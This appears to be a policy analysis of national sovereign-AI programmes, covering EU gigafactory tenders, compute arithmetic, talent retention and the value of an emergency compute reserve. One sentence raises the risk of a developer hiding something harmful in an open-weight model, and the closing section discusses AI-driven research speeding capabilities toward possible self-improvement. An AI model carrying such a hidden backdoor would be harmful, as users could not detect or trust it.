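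This is a sensible way to protect taxpayers, because they pay for computing time only once it is available. But it also means a gigafactory needs large private customers, and Europe has few. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the tender rules allow big foreign cloud companies to act as anchor customers, and that the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American. At least in its early years, the programme could end up building data centres for the companies it was meant to make Europe less reliant on.

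High running costs will make it harder to find European customers. McNeil cites a European Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. A European start-up that only wants cheap computing power may therefore prefer to rent it from an American company.

When the EU asked who might be interested, it received 76 proposals from 16 countries, and in September 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming". Formal bidding opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids alone was weak evidence that they had lost interest.

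The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. Bids for the three larger sites were still due in December. A site has up to 18 months to start operating after its contract is signed, so most of the gigafactories will probably not open before late 2028.

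They will also start small. Agence Europe reports that each site needs only 25,000 chips in the first phase, about as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now. Seven sites of that size would have 175,000 chips, compared with at least 600,000 if the EU completes the whole plan.

### The UAE, Korea and India

The UAE has the most ambitious plans of any small country. It is to host Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would be the first site outside the United States in OpenAI's Stargate programme. The site would draw one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The UAE contributes cheap energy and a lot of money, and in return it gets chips in numbers that most countries would struggle to buy. The gigawatt is a planned figure and should not count as computing power until the chips are licensed and running.

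With the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which is already operating, the UAE has bought more control over where its data is stored than over the technology that processes it. The cloud's roughly 4,000 chips serve government departments and regulated industries, whose data stays in the country. But Oracle runs the cloud, Nvidia makes the chips, and the American subsidiary or partner of Deloitte helps put the system to use.

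South Korea has tried harder to build up its own companies. Its government announced a $75 billion plan in June 2025. The official in charge wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Nandlall reports that the state promised to obtain 10,000 AI chips within a year so that a national computing centre could open early. Korea still had to buy those chips abroad, so it is far from full-stack sovereignty.

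South Korea's language model programme is a contest in which several teams build models from scratch with government support, and the government periodically drops the weaker teams. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Chinese model, Qwen. The contest avoids relying on a single company, an approach that went badly for several of the older programmes. But the rule against foreign components may lead teams to spend time rebuilding components they could have downloaded, and it does not apply to chips.

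The contest has already produced working models. SK Telecom worked on A.X K1 for about four months, then released it for anyone to download, modify and use commercially. SK Telecom obtained the chips itself, so public grants covered only part of the cost.

India took a cheaper route to computing power through a $1.25 billion national programme that subsidises researchers and companies renting chips from approved private providers. By the end of 2025, more than 38,000 chips were available this way. The government does not have to wait for one giant data centre, and it can change providers as chips improve. Sarvam AI has since released its own language models. Subsidised access has helped Indian developers get started, but they still use foreign chips, and it is too early to say whether many of these developers will become competitive.

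### How large is a national model?

A simple rule gives a rough estimate of how much computation it takes to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

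A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for any one token. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

Counting all 519 billion parameters would give an answer about 16 times too high.

The estimate is plausible given the hardware. SK Telecom started with 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips, increased this to 1,536, and trained the model for about 73 days. If it used 1,300 chips on average, the estimate implies that each performed about 240 trillion useful operations a second, roughly an eighth of the chip's theoretical maximum at the precision SK Telecom used. Real training always falls well short of that maximum.

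American companies rarely publish these figures for their best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 250 times as many as A.X K1. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more.

The table shows how long each training run would take on four sets of chips if every chip ran at the speed SK Telecom achieved. Newer chips are several times faster, so the gigafactory's actual times would be shorter than those shown, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

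| Computer | Chips | A.X K1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ | 320 | 10 months | 200 years |
| SK Telecom's cluster | about 1,300 | 73 days | 50 years |
| A gigafactory at first | 25,000 | 4 days | 2.6 years |
| A large gigafactory when complete | 100,000 | 1 day | 8 months |

A completed gigafactory could therefore train a model on the scale of the 2025 American frontier, but not until 2029 or later, and only if one developer could use the whole site for months. The operator will also have promised computing time to public researchers, start-ups and perhaps foreign cloud companies.

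Training a model with 250 times less computation reduces its usefulness by a smaller factor. Developers can get more from the same computation each year as training methods improve, and some tasks, such as summarising a Korean tax form, don't require the best models available. For tasks that do, Korea will have to rent models from abroad.

### Why do so many countries start from someone else's model?

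Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training a new one. A developer downloads the trained parameters, then continues training on local text and examples of good answers. If SK Telecom had started from a foreign model of the same size and added 100 billion tokens of Korean, it would have needed about one per cent of the computation it used to train its own. It could also have started from a better model than it was able to train itself.

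About 63 projects in the CNAS index involve models, and 25 of them disclose which existing model they started from. Fourteen used Llama, from the American company Meta. Models from Mistral (France), Google (US) and Alibaba (China) were the next most common. Another 21 projects are training smaller models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

Several countries can end up building on the same foreign model. The Indonesian model Sahabat-AI has the slogan "built by Indonesians for Indonesians". The Singapore government says GoTo, which developed Sahabat-AI, started from SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that Singapore paid for. Singapore developed SEA-LION with help from Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia. This is efficient and gives Indonesians a model that understands their language, but Indonesia would still depend on Google or Alibaba for a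 better version.

Chatham House argues that relying on a foreign open-weight model is much better than relying on a closed one. The June 2026 ban supports this, because no government can remotely switch off a copy already running on someone else's computers. Open-weight models have also become very good. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts cited in GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way* say it performs almost as well as the best American models.

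A country needs far fewer chips to run such a model than to train one. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An H200 chip has about 140, so 20 chips could hold one copy. Serving a whole civil service would take many more, but even a fairly small country could afford this kind of fallback, which is what García-Herrero and Dutta have in mind.

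The main risk is that developers stop releasing good open-weight models. Meta or a Chinese company could decide to keep its next model private, or its government could order it to. Users may also worry that the developer has hidden something harmful in the model, which is hard to rule out by inspecting the parameters. A government can reduce the first risk by keeping copies of several models, but the copies will gradually become outdated.

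These risks are the best argument for training some models from scratch. Engineers who have trained a model know much more about how to judge and repair a foreign one, and could train another if they had to. Switzerland's Apertus project also published an open model that outsiders can audit, which is useful to a court or hospital that has to explain its decisions. Neither benefit requires a model that can compete with OpenAI's. A government that pays for a national model should say whether it expects customers or mainly experience, because the project could easily give engineers experience without attracting customers.

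### Singapore chooses not to compete

Singapore's government decided not to build a frontier model. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said in May 2026 that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI". The country has little land, limited electricity and climate targets that large data centres would make harder to meet.

The government is instead concentrating on uses of AI in manufacturing, finance, transport and health care, and has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and training between 2025 and 2030. Some of the research is on methods that need less computing power. SEA-LION fills a gap that foreign companies had left, and organisations in the region have used it more than 60 times, including in hospitals and schools. This goal is much easier to reach than matching Google, and its benefits are easier to see.

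Foreign companies will provide most of the computing power. Amazon plans to spend S$23.5 billion on its cloud and other operations in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft plans to spend S$7 billion by 2029. Their combined planned spending is about 30 times the government's research budget. Public money also goes to foreign clouds through a S$150 million scheme that gives local companies credits and advice from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026.

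The arrangement resembles Singapore's drug industry, where foreign companies own most of the large plants. In both cases, the companies bring money and equipment that Singapore could not easily provide. But people in Seattle make the decisions about the most important facilities, much as people in Basel did for the drug industry.

Singapore's own research computers are far smaller. ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 Nvidia chips. The government is adding a larger machine, ASPIRE 2B, from 2026, and plans to use cloud services and computing centres in partner countries when researchers need more capacity. That is a cheap way to handle busy periods, but Singapore would lose this extra capacity first if a foreign government cut off access.

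## Can governments attract and keep AI researchers?

In 2017 Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy, and it spent most of the money on researchers rather than computers. The official evaluation of the strategy's second phase, ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), found that the professors the strategy funds were training almost twice as many graduates as planned. It also found that many Canadian AI companies sell their inventions or move abroad.

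Talent policy can have four aims that need different tools, so a country can do well at one and badly at another.

| Aim | Main tools | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Training people | University places, scholarships, apprenticeships | Graduates who can do the work |
| Recruiting them | Visas, start-up grants, laboratories | Arrivals from abroad |
| Keeping them | Long funding, secure residence | People still there years later |
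| Getting firms to employ them at home | Support for local companies, public contracts | Jobs with employers in the country |

Governments usually publish figures for the first two, which they can influence most directly.

### What persuades a researcher to move?

Senior AI researchers mostly want good pay, plenty of compute, strong colleagues and a chance to work on frontier models. Pay is the hardest of these for a government to match. China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million. A public salary may still attract people early in their careers, or those who want to live near their families.

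Private companies control nearly all the frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies released 87 notable models in 2025 and a university released one. A government that can't train such a model itself has to persuade a company to open a laboratory. Singapore has done this with Google DeepMind, where a Singaporean leads a team working on Google's Gemini models.

Governments can buy compute, though often slowly. Canada set aside C$40 million for AI computers for its researchers, and most stages of the project ran one to two years late. Equipment was scarce, and the organisations took a long time to agree on how to share it. By then, language models had increased demand so much that the people involved saw the new machines as a stopgap.

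Good colleagues are also hard to provide, because each researcher's decision depends on who else is coming. A government could more easily offer longer funding cycles and stable rules, neither of which requires matching Meta's salaries. The biologists Singapore recruited complained about short funding cycles and changing rules.

### What did Canada get for its money?

The first phase of Canada's national AI strategy cost C$125 million over five years and supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The second phase provides C$443.8 million between 2021 and 2031. Nearly half of that goes to the research organisation CIFAR, largely to fund professors known as AI Chairs.

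There were 129 of these professors in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 for March 2026. In a survey, 61 per cent said they had considered a research post abroad, and 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. The programme probably kept some of them in Canada. But grant recipients have a reason to praise their grants, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar professors who had no such grant.

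The professors supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160. The evaluation didn't track where these graduates went to work, so it can't show how many stayed in Canada. Its evidence on local demand for AI workers is mixed. Only 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, yet about a third of the companies that worked with the institutes said a lack of skilled workers was one of their biggest problems. Graduates may leave despite such shortages if Canadian companies can't match American pay.

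The intellectual property often went to the United States. According to ISED, American companies dominate both the purchase of Canadian AI inventions and investment in them, and 62 per cent of venture capital in Canada came from abroad in 2022–23. The AI Chairs filed 68 per cent of their intellectual property in other countries, but this is less worrying because an inventor who wants to sell in the United States needs protection there, whoever owns the invention.

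Canada's share of elite AI researchers also shrank. In 2019 it had 10 per cent of the world's top 0.5 per cent, second only to the United States. By 2022 it had 3 per cent and ranked sixth. The group is small enough that a few people moving can change the result. Still, the evaluation gives a plausible explanation, which is that Canada's pool of researchers grew but other countries' pools grew faster. Something similar happened to Europe's chip industry.

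The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, argues in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* that leadership in research has not brought broad gains in innovation or productivity. The government seems to have reached a similar view. The main parts of its new plan, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), include a "sovereign AI foundation" and help for Canadian AI companies to grow.

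### Which scientists went back to China?

China's Young Thousand Talents programme has had a more rigorous evaluation, though the programme covered all of science and engineering, not just AI. Between 2011 and 2017 it offered more than 3,500 young researchers money to move to China full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Most recruits were born in China and had earned their graduate degrees abroad.

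*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) examined the program's first four groups, comparing 399 scientists who accepted an offer with 73 who turned one down. The figures come from a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
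|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

China recruited good young scientists but had more trouble recruiting those who already had their own laboratories. Top researchers also preferred the West because officials there interfered less, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

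Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but stayed at a university abroad. The returnees later published 27 per cent more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. After the researchers allowed for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Money and staff would then explain about 70 per cent of the returnees' advantage in last-author papers: (2.4 − 1.4) ÷ (2.4 − 1).

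Matching can't rule out that the researchers who returned were more ambitious than those who stayed abroad, and paper counts don't show how long the returnees remained in China. The returnees did especially well in chemistry and the life sciences, where a researcher needs costly equipment and a large team. Much AI research now has similar needs, so a government might get more from giving a promising 32-year-old a laboratory and a share of a supercomputer than from bidding for a famous researcher.

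### How many graduates stay in the UAE?

The United Arab Emirates founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The university serves to recruit foreigners as much as to train students, and only 14 of the 111 graduates in its first two classes were Emirati. MBZUAI's *2023 Annual Employment Report* (2026) gives the first job or doctoral place each graduate took within a year.

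| First outcome | January 2023 class | June 2023 class |
|---|---|---|
| Job in the UAE | 22 | 26 |
| Job abroad | 13 | 6 |
| Doctorate in the UAE | 13 | 20 |
| Doctorate abroad | 2 | 5 |
| Not disclosed | 2 | 2 |

Among graduates who took jobs, the share staying in the UAE rose from 63 to 81 per cent. The 63 per cent figure may be too low, because the university's table lists all six employed Emiratis in the January class as working abroad, which looks like a mistake. If they stayed, the share was 80 per cent.

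But the university itself hired about 20 of the 48 graduates who took jobs in the UAE, according to its list of graduates. Only about a quarter of the 111 graduates went straight to another employer in the country. At least two of those the university hired as researchers later left for companies based in Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

The university still advertises a rate of nearly 80 per cent, for example in Mid-East.Info's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial*. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI graduates record AI cohort* shows that the figure covers the twelve months after graduation. This is a good result for a new university, but one year is too short to show whether graduates have settled.

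### Who counts as an AI practitioner in Singapore?

In December 2023 Singapore announced that it would triple its number of AI practitioners to 15,000 within five years. Lawrence Wong, then the deputy prime minister, described them as "data, machine learning scientists and engineers", according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Aims to Triple AI Workforce to 15,000, Wong Says* (2023). Most such people adapt and run AI systems for banks, hospitals and other employers. Smart Nation Singapore's official summary separately lists the world's top "AI creators" as people the country hopes to attract.

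Singapore's target for AI practitioners counts both trained locals and foreign hires, so the country could meet it mostly through work visas. In its May 2026 update, the government reports "good momentum" but doesn't give the current number of practitioners, so readers can't calculate what share of the promised increase it has delivered.

Singapore's target requires roughly 2,000 more practitioners a year. Its nine-month AI apprenticeship has trained over 400 people since 2018, according to the digital ministry's reply to a parliamentary question (MDDI, 2026), or more than 600, according to the International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026). Even the higher figure averages only about 100 a year. More than 85 per cent of the apprentices went on to AI engineering jobs, so the scheme seems to work well for the few who get in.

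Most of the rest will have to come from universities, other courses and abroad. Goode, Kim and Deng (2023), in *Examining Singapore's AI Progress*, report that the country produced 2,800 information technology graduates in 2020, when it expected to need 60,000 more technology workers by 2024. The International Science Council says shortages remain acute and Singapore still relies heavily on foreigners. Even so, Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI.

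The government hasn't dropped the 15,000 target, but its update puts more emphasis on helping 100,000 other workers use AI in their jobs, starting with accountants and lawyers. This suits a country that expects to gain mainly from using AI. It also gives ministers a much larger number to announce, though that number doesn't measure how many specialists the country has.

### Where do the top researchers work now?

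China has overtaken the United States on the usual measure of AI talent, which is based on who publishes at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the earlier figures. There are two estimates for 2025. One is from the think tank Carnegie China, reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and the other is from The Economist, which sampled 600 NeurIPS papers.

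| Year | Working in the US | Working in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | The Information |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | The Information |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | The Economist |

China has gained AI researchers mainly by keeping its own graduates. In 2019, about a third of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were still there, and by 2025 the share was 68 per cent. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 to 28 per cent. China has had much less success with foreigners, despite generous grants and a new visa for scientists. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*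 (2026).

The United States has kept most of the researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later. Ten had gone to China and three elsewhere. The American share of top researchers has fallen mostly because fewer Chinese students now go to the United States and because China produces many more researchers.

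Counts based on conference papers probably overstate China's lead. Chinese academics often need papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. Using a broader count, Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and that it produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

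### Have American restrictions helped other countries?

Moving to the United States became harder in 2025. That September President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Google can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but most universities and start-ups can't. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links to institutions in China. Cuts to research funding also made research careers in the United States less secure, for Americans as well as foreigners.

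The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. These figures imply that the number had already fallen by about 45 per cent before the last year (0.11 ÷ 0.20 = 0.55). Recent policies may well explain much of the latest drop, but they don't explain the earlier decline. Better jobs in China are one likely reason for it.

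Other governments saw an opportunity to recruit researchers. In 2025 the European Union promised €500 million over three years, and Japan announced ¥100 billion. Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund was meant to bring 60 to 80 people to the country, at about £700,000 to £900,000 each. These offers cover many fields, so AI will get only part of the money. Foreign universities are also promising American scientists steady funding and academic freedom, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026).

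Europe's new offers to researchers have had little visible effect in AI so far. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Ma and Yang's study for Carnegie China, finds Europe faltering and the rest of Asia gaining ground. But the offers had barely begun in 2025, the latest year with figures, and a professor with a family and a laboratory may take two or three years to move.

### Can one star start a field?

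Geoffrey Hinton is the best example of a foreign researcher whom a country attracted and kept. Born in Britain, he moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987 with support from CIFAR. In 2012, he and two students built an image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. That was 25 years after his move, and a review after five or ten years would probably have found little to justify the cost. Canada also had Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton, so Hinton wasn't solely responsible for its success in AI research.

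Hinton's story also supports the opposite claim, that hubs train people for foreign employers. In 2013 Google bought the company he had founded with the two students, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in California.

In China, a few returnees have had a large effect. Of the ten people in the group Sheehan and Zhuang studied who went there, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

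None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, though DeepSeek's engineers may have learned from professors who trained abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that a Hoover Institution and Stanford study also found frontier researchers in China who had never trained, worked or published abroad. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in concluding that people who never left China are building the country's frontier AI, as Yang's career shows. But a country with enough good universities and companies doesn't seem to need a foreign star. In a country without these, a star has few students to teach and nowhere to send them afterwards, which was part of Singapore's problem in biology.

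For decades, China trained people for foreign employers. About 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there long-term. Even now, about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, as many as have one from the United States. China began to keep more of its graduates once its own companies could offer them frontier work. Taiwan's engineers also had local chipmakers to join after training in America. Canada has trained people well for years, but fewer of its companies have grown large enough to compete to hire them.

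Some researchers work for foreign employers without leaving their home country. A Singaporean at Google DeepMind's office in Singapore pays tax there and can teach local colleagues, although Google owns the results. Governments should count these researchers separately from those who emigrate and those who work for domestic firms.

### What would count as keeping them?

A first-year figure can't distinguish a country that keeps its graduates from one that only delays their departure. If the same share of those remaining leaves every year, the share still there is:

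share remaining = (1 − yearly loss)^years

The American figure of 87 per cent after six years implies a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year. The table compares that with two scenarios for a university that loses a fifth of its graduates in the first year.

| Pattern of departures | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rate throughout | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| 20% in the first year, then the American rate | 80% | 73% | 65% |
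| 20% every year | 80% | 33% | 11% |

MBZUAI's 80 per cent fits either of the last two rows. People who want to leave often do so straight after graduating, so the worst case is unlikely, but only a later count can confirm this.

A graduate or recruit should count as retained if, after five years, they live in the country and do AI work for an employer the programme doesn't fund. By then most obligations to stay have ended, such as the three years Singapore requires of subsidised foreign students. Canada's AI Chairs have five-year funding, so they should be checked again a year or two after it runs out. The retention rate should be based on everyone who started, including those the programme can no longer find.

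After ten years, the count should include the people and companies that a researcher leaves behind. A professor who trains ten people who still work in the country, then goes home after eight years, has done more for it than one who stays and trains nobody. A new hub that kept 60 per cent of its researchers for five years and 50 per cent for ten would be doing well. This is a judgement, because none of these four governments seems to publish the figures needed to test it.

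## How far does the record carry over to AI, and what does it predict?

A government that recruits AI researchers has much the same problems as one that recruited biologists or chip engineers. Computing power and models have fewer close precedents. AI improves faster than drugs or chips did, its hardware wears out sooner, and anyone can download some of its best products for free. Each difference makes some national programmes easier than the older record suggests and others harder.

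### Models improve faster than governments buy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete in half of its attempts. The time horizon was at first doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

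Suppose a government takes 24 months to go from a tender to a working data centre. The growth in time horizons over that period is:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

The call for bids for the EU's gigafactories, for example, opened in July 2026, and the European Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026).

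| Delay | Growth at the 2025 rate | Growth at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24-month procurement | 11 times | 100 times |
| Gigafactories open in mid-2028 (23 months) | 10 times | 84 times |
| Gigafactories open at the end of 2028 (29 months) | 18 times | 270 times |

These are extrapolations, and small errors in the doubling time make a large difference. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but even that would turn the hundredfold increase into anything from 67 to 170 times.

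This calculation measures the ability of models, not the value of a data centre. A chip that a government orders in 2026 will do as many operations a second in 2028. Better models could even make it more valuable, since an hour of computing would then do more useful work. But the plan goes out of date, including the models officials expected to run, the staff they expected to need and the companies they expected as customers. The delay would matter less if the tender fixed the service and the price and let the operator choose the chips and models later.

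The hundredfold figure also overstates how much ordinary work will change. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

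The writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Some gap is normal because real work is messier than a test, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

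Rapid progress is therefore a much bigger problem for programmes that have to specify their purchases years ahead than for one like India's, which subsidises chip rental.

### Hardware that ages, and its cost

Singapore's prepared land at Tuas was still useful to drug companies twenty years later. AI chips lose their value much sooner, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Suppose a €4 billion gigafactory spends half its money on computing equipment that lasts five years. That equipment loses €400 million in value a year, whether or not the gigafactory has customers. If half the equipment sits idle for the first two years, €400 million is wasted.

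Chips age fast, which makes a slow start more expensive but also limits how long a bad choice of chips can do harm. The building and its power connection last much longer and can serve a second generation of chips.

Capital is a bigger obstacle. Taiwan spent $10 million on its RCA programme and $100 million on TSMC's first factory. Even adjusted for inflation, those sums are tiny beside current spending on AI. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Chatham House. The EU's planned €20 billion for computing infrastructure is about 5 per cent of the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate programme is supposed to cost.

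Chatham House also reports that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year. This is a better guide for planning a data centre than METR's doubling time. If this growth continues, a site with just enough power to train a frontier model when officials design it will have a quarter of the power needed to train one two years later. Better training methods will help the site's users, but also their competitors.

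The cost of capital is a serious problem for a country that wants to train frontier models, but much less of one for a country that only wants to run or adapt them, since about 20 chips can hold a copy of one of the best open-weight models.

### Is a free model as good as a foreign licence?

Using AI is far easier than making chips was, because a developer in Nairobi or Hanoi can download a recent open-weight model today. No older programme had comparable access to technology. Taiwan, for example, needed a licence, a willing American company and a year of training abroad to obtain chip technology that was already several years old.

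Downloading a model teaches less than licensing a technology did, though. ITRI's engineers learned how RCA ran a factory, but a model's parameters don't show how its developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. People who adapt a model do learn something about how it works, probably more than they would from using a finished chip but less than ITRI's engineers learned in Ohio. A free download also gives no country an advantage over its neighbours, which can download the same file. Open-weight models can therefore narrow the gap in what countries can do with AI without helping any of them build a competitive industry.

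AI is also useful in far more of the economy than a cancer drug is. García-Herrero and Dutta cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that long-run power depends more on how well a country adopts a general-purpose technology than on who invents it. South Korea's heavy-industry drive partly fits this argument, because industries that bought the new steel and machinery grew faster too. A country can benefit from AI in its hospitals and ports without having a successful AI company. This makes it easier for a national programme to do some good but weakens the case for paying to produce AI at home, because a hospital gets most of the benefit from a foreign model.

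AI adoption doesn't happen by itself either. Indonesia has over 280 million people and a large digital economy, yet Chatham House finds that gaps in skills, literacy and internet access limit the country's use of AI. Chatham House also warns that too much emphasis on research could be a "short-term trap".

Some governments want AI mainly for security, which changes what counts as success. The University of New South Wales had to close its Singapore campus because too few students came, but an emergency computing reserve doesn't need customers. A lack of customers was the most common cause of failure in the older programmes, and also the most visible sign of it. A company with no sales eventually closes, whereas an unused reserve can be out of date for years before anyone notices. A government can find out whether the reserve still works only by rehearsing, for example by moving a ministry's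 services to it for a day.

### The case that the old record is too gloomy

Most of the older programmes tried to build an industry that could win customers, so their failures to win market share are weak evidence about whether a state can insure itself against losing access to AI. García-Herrero and Dutta report that the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice in June 2026 to restrict its newest models. Anthropic said the order didn't specify the government's security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, 18 days later, after reviewing those concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

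China can do this too. García-Herrero and Dutta point out that it extended its export controls on rare earths twice in 2025. In January 2026 it also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

A rough formula gives the most a reserve could be worth:

value per year = cut-offs per year × days each one lasts × loss per day × share of the loss avoided

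Suppose a country loses $10 million for each day without its usual models, expects one 18-day cut-off every five years, and has a reserve that would prevent 70 per cent of the loss. The reserve is worth about $25 million a year. The EU estimates that a whole data centre costs €50,000 per chip, so that amount would pay for roughly 2,000 chips that last five years, not counting electricity and staff.

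The reserve's value depends heavily on how quickly the country can switch to it. If switching takes nine days, the value falls by half, and if it takes three weeks, the reserve is worth nothing in a cut-off like the one in June. With a six-month cut-off and a nine-day switch, it would be worth about $240 million a year. This suggests starting with a small reserve that works on the first day and expanding it if a long cut-off looks likely.

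The shared reserve that García-Herrero and Dutta propose has a practical problem, because insurance pools work best when members suffer losses at different times, and in June every foreign customer lost access on the same day. The reserve would need enough capacity for all its members' essential services at once, and rules on who goes first if it falls short.

### The case that it is not gloomy enough

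RCA taught Taiwan's engineers how to run its factories, but today's leading AI companies guard their methods. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Latecomers in chipmaking learned a lot from the leaders' production, and latecomers in AI will learn less if the leading companies manage to keep their methods secret.

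A leading developer's models may also help it build better ones. METR estimates that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the speed-up (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Suppose a national laboratory starts one year behind a company, and for the next two years the company works at double speed while the laboratory continues at the old rate. Measured at the old rate, the company makes four years of progress and the laboratory makes two, so the laboratory ends up three years behind.

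A national laboratory can also use AI to speed up its research, so the gap should grow more slowly than this. But the laboratory can use only the models that companies release, and a company worried about competitors might keep its best research model to itself.

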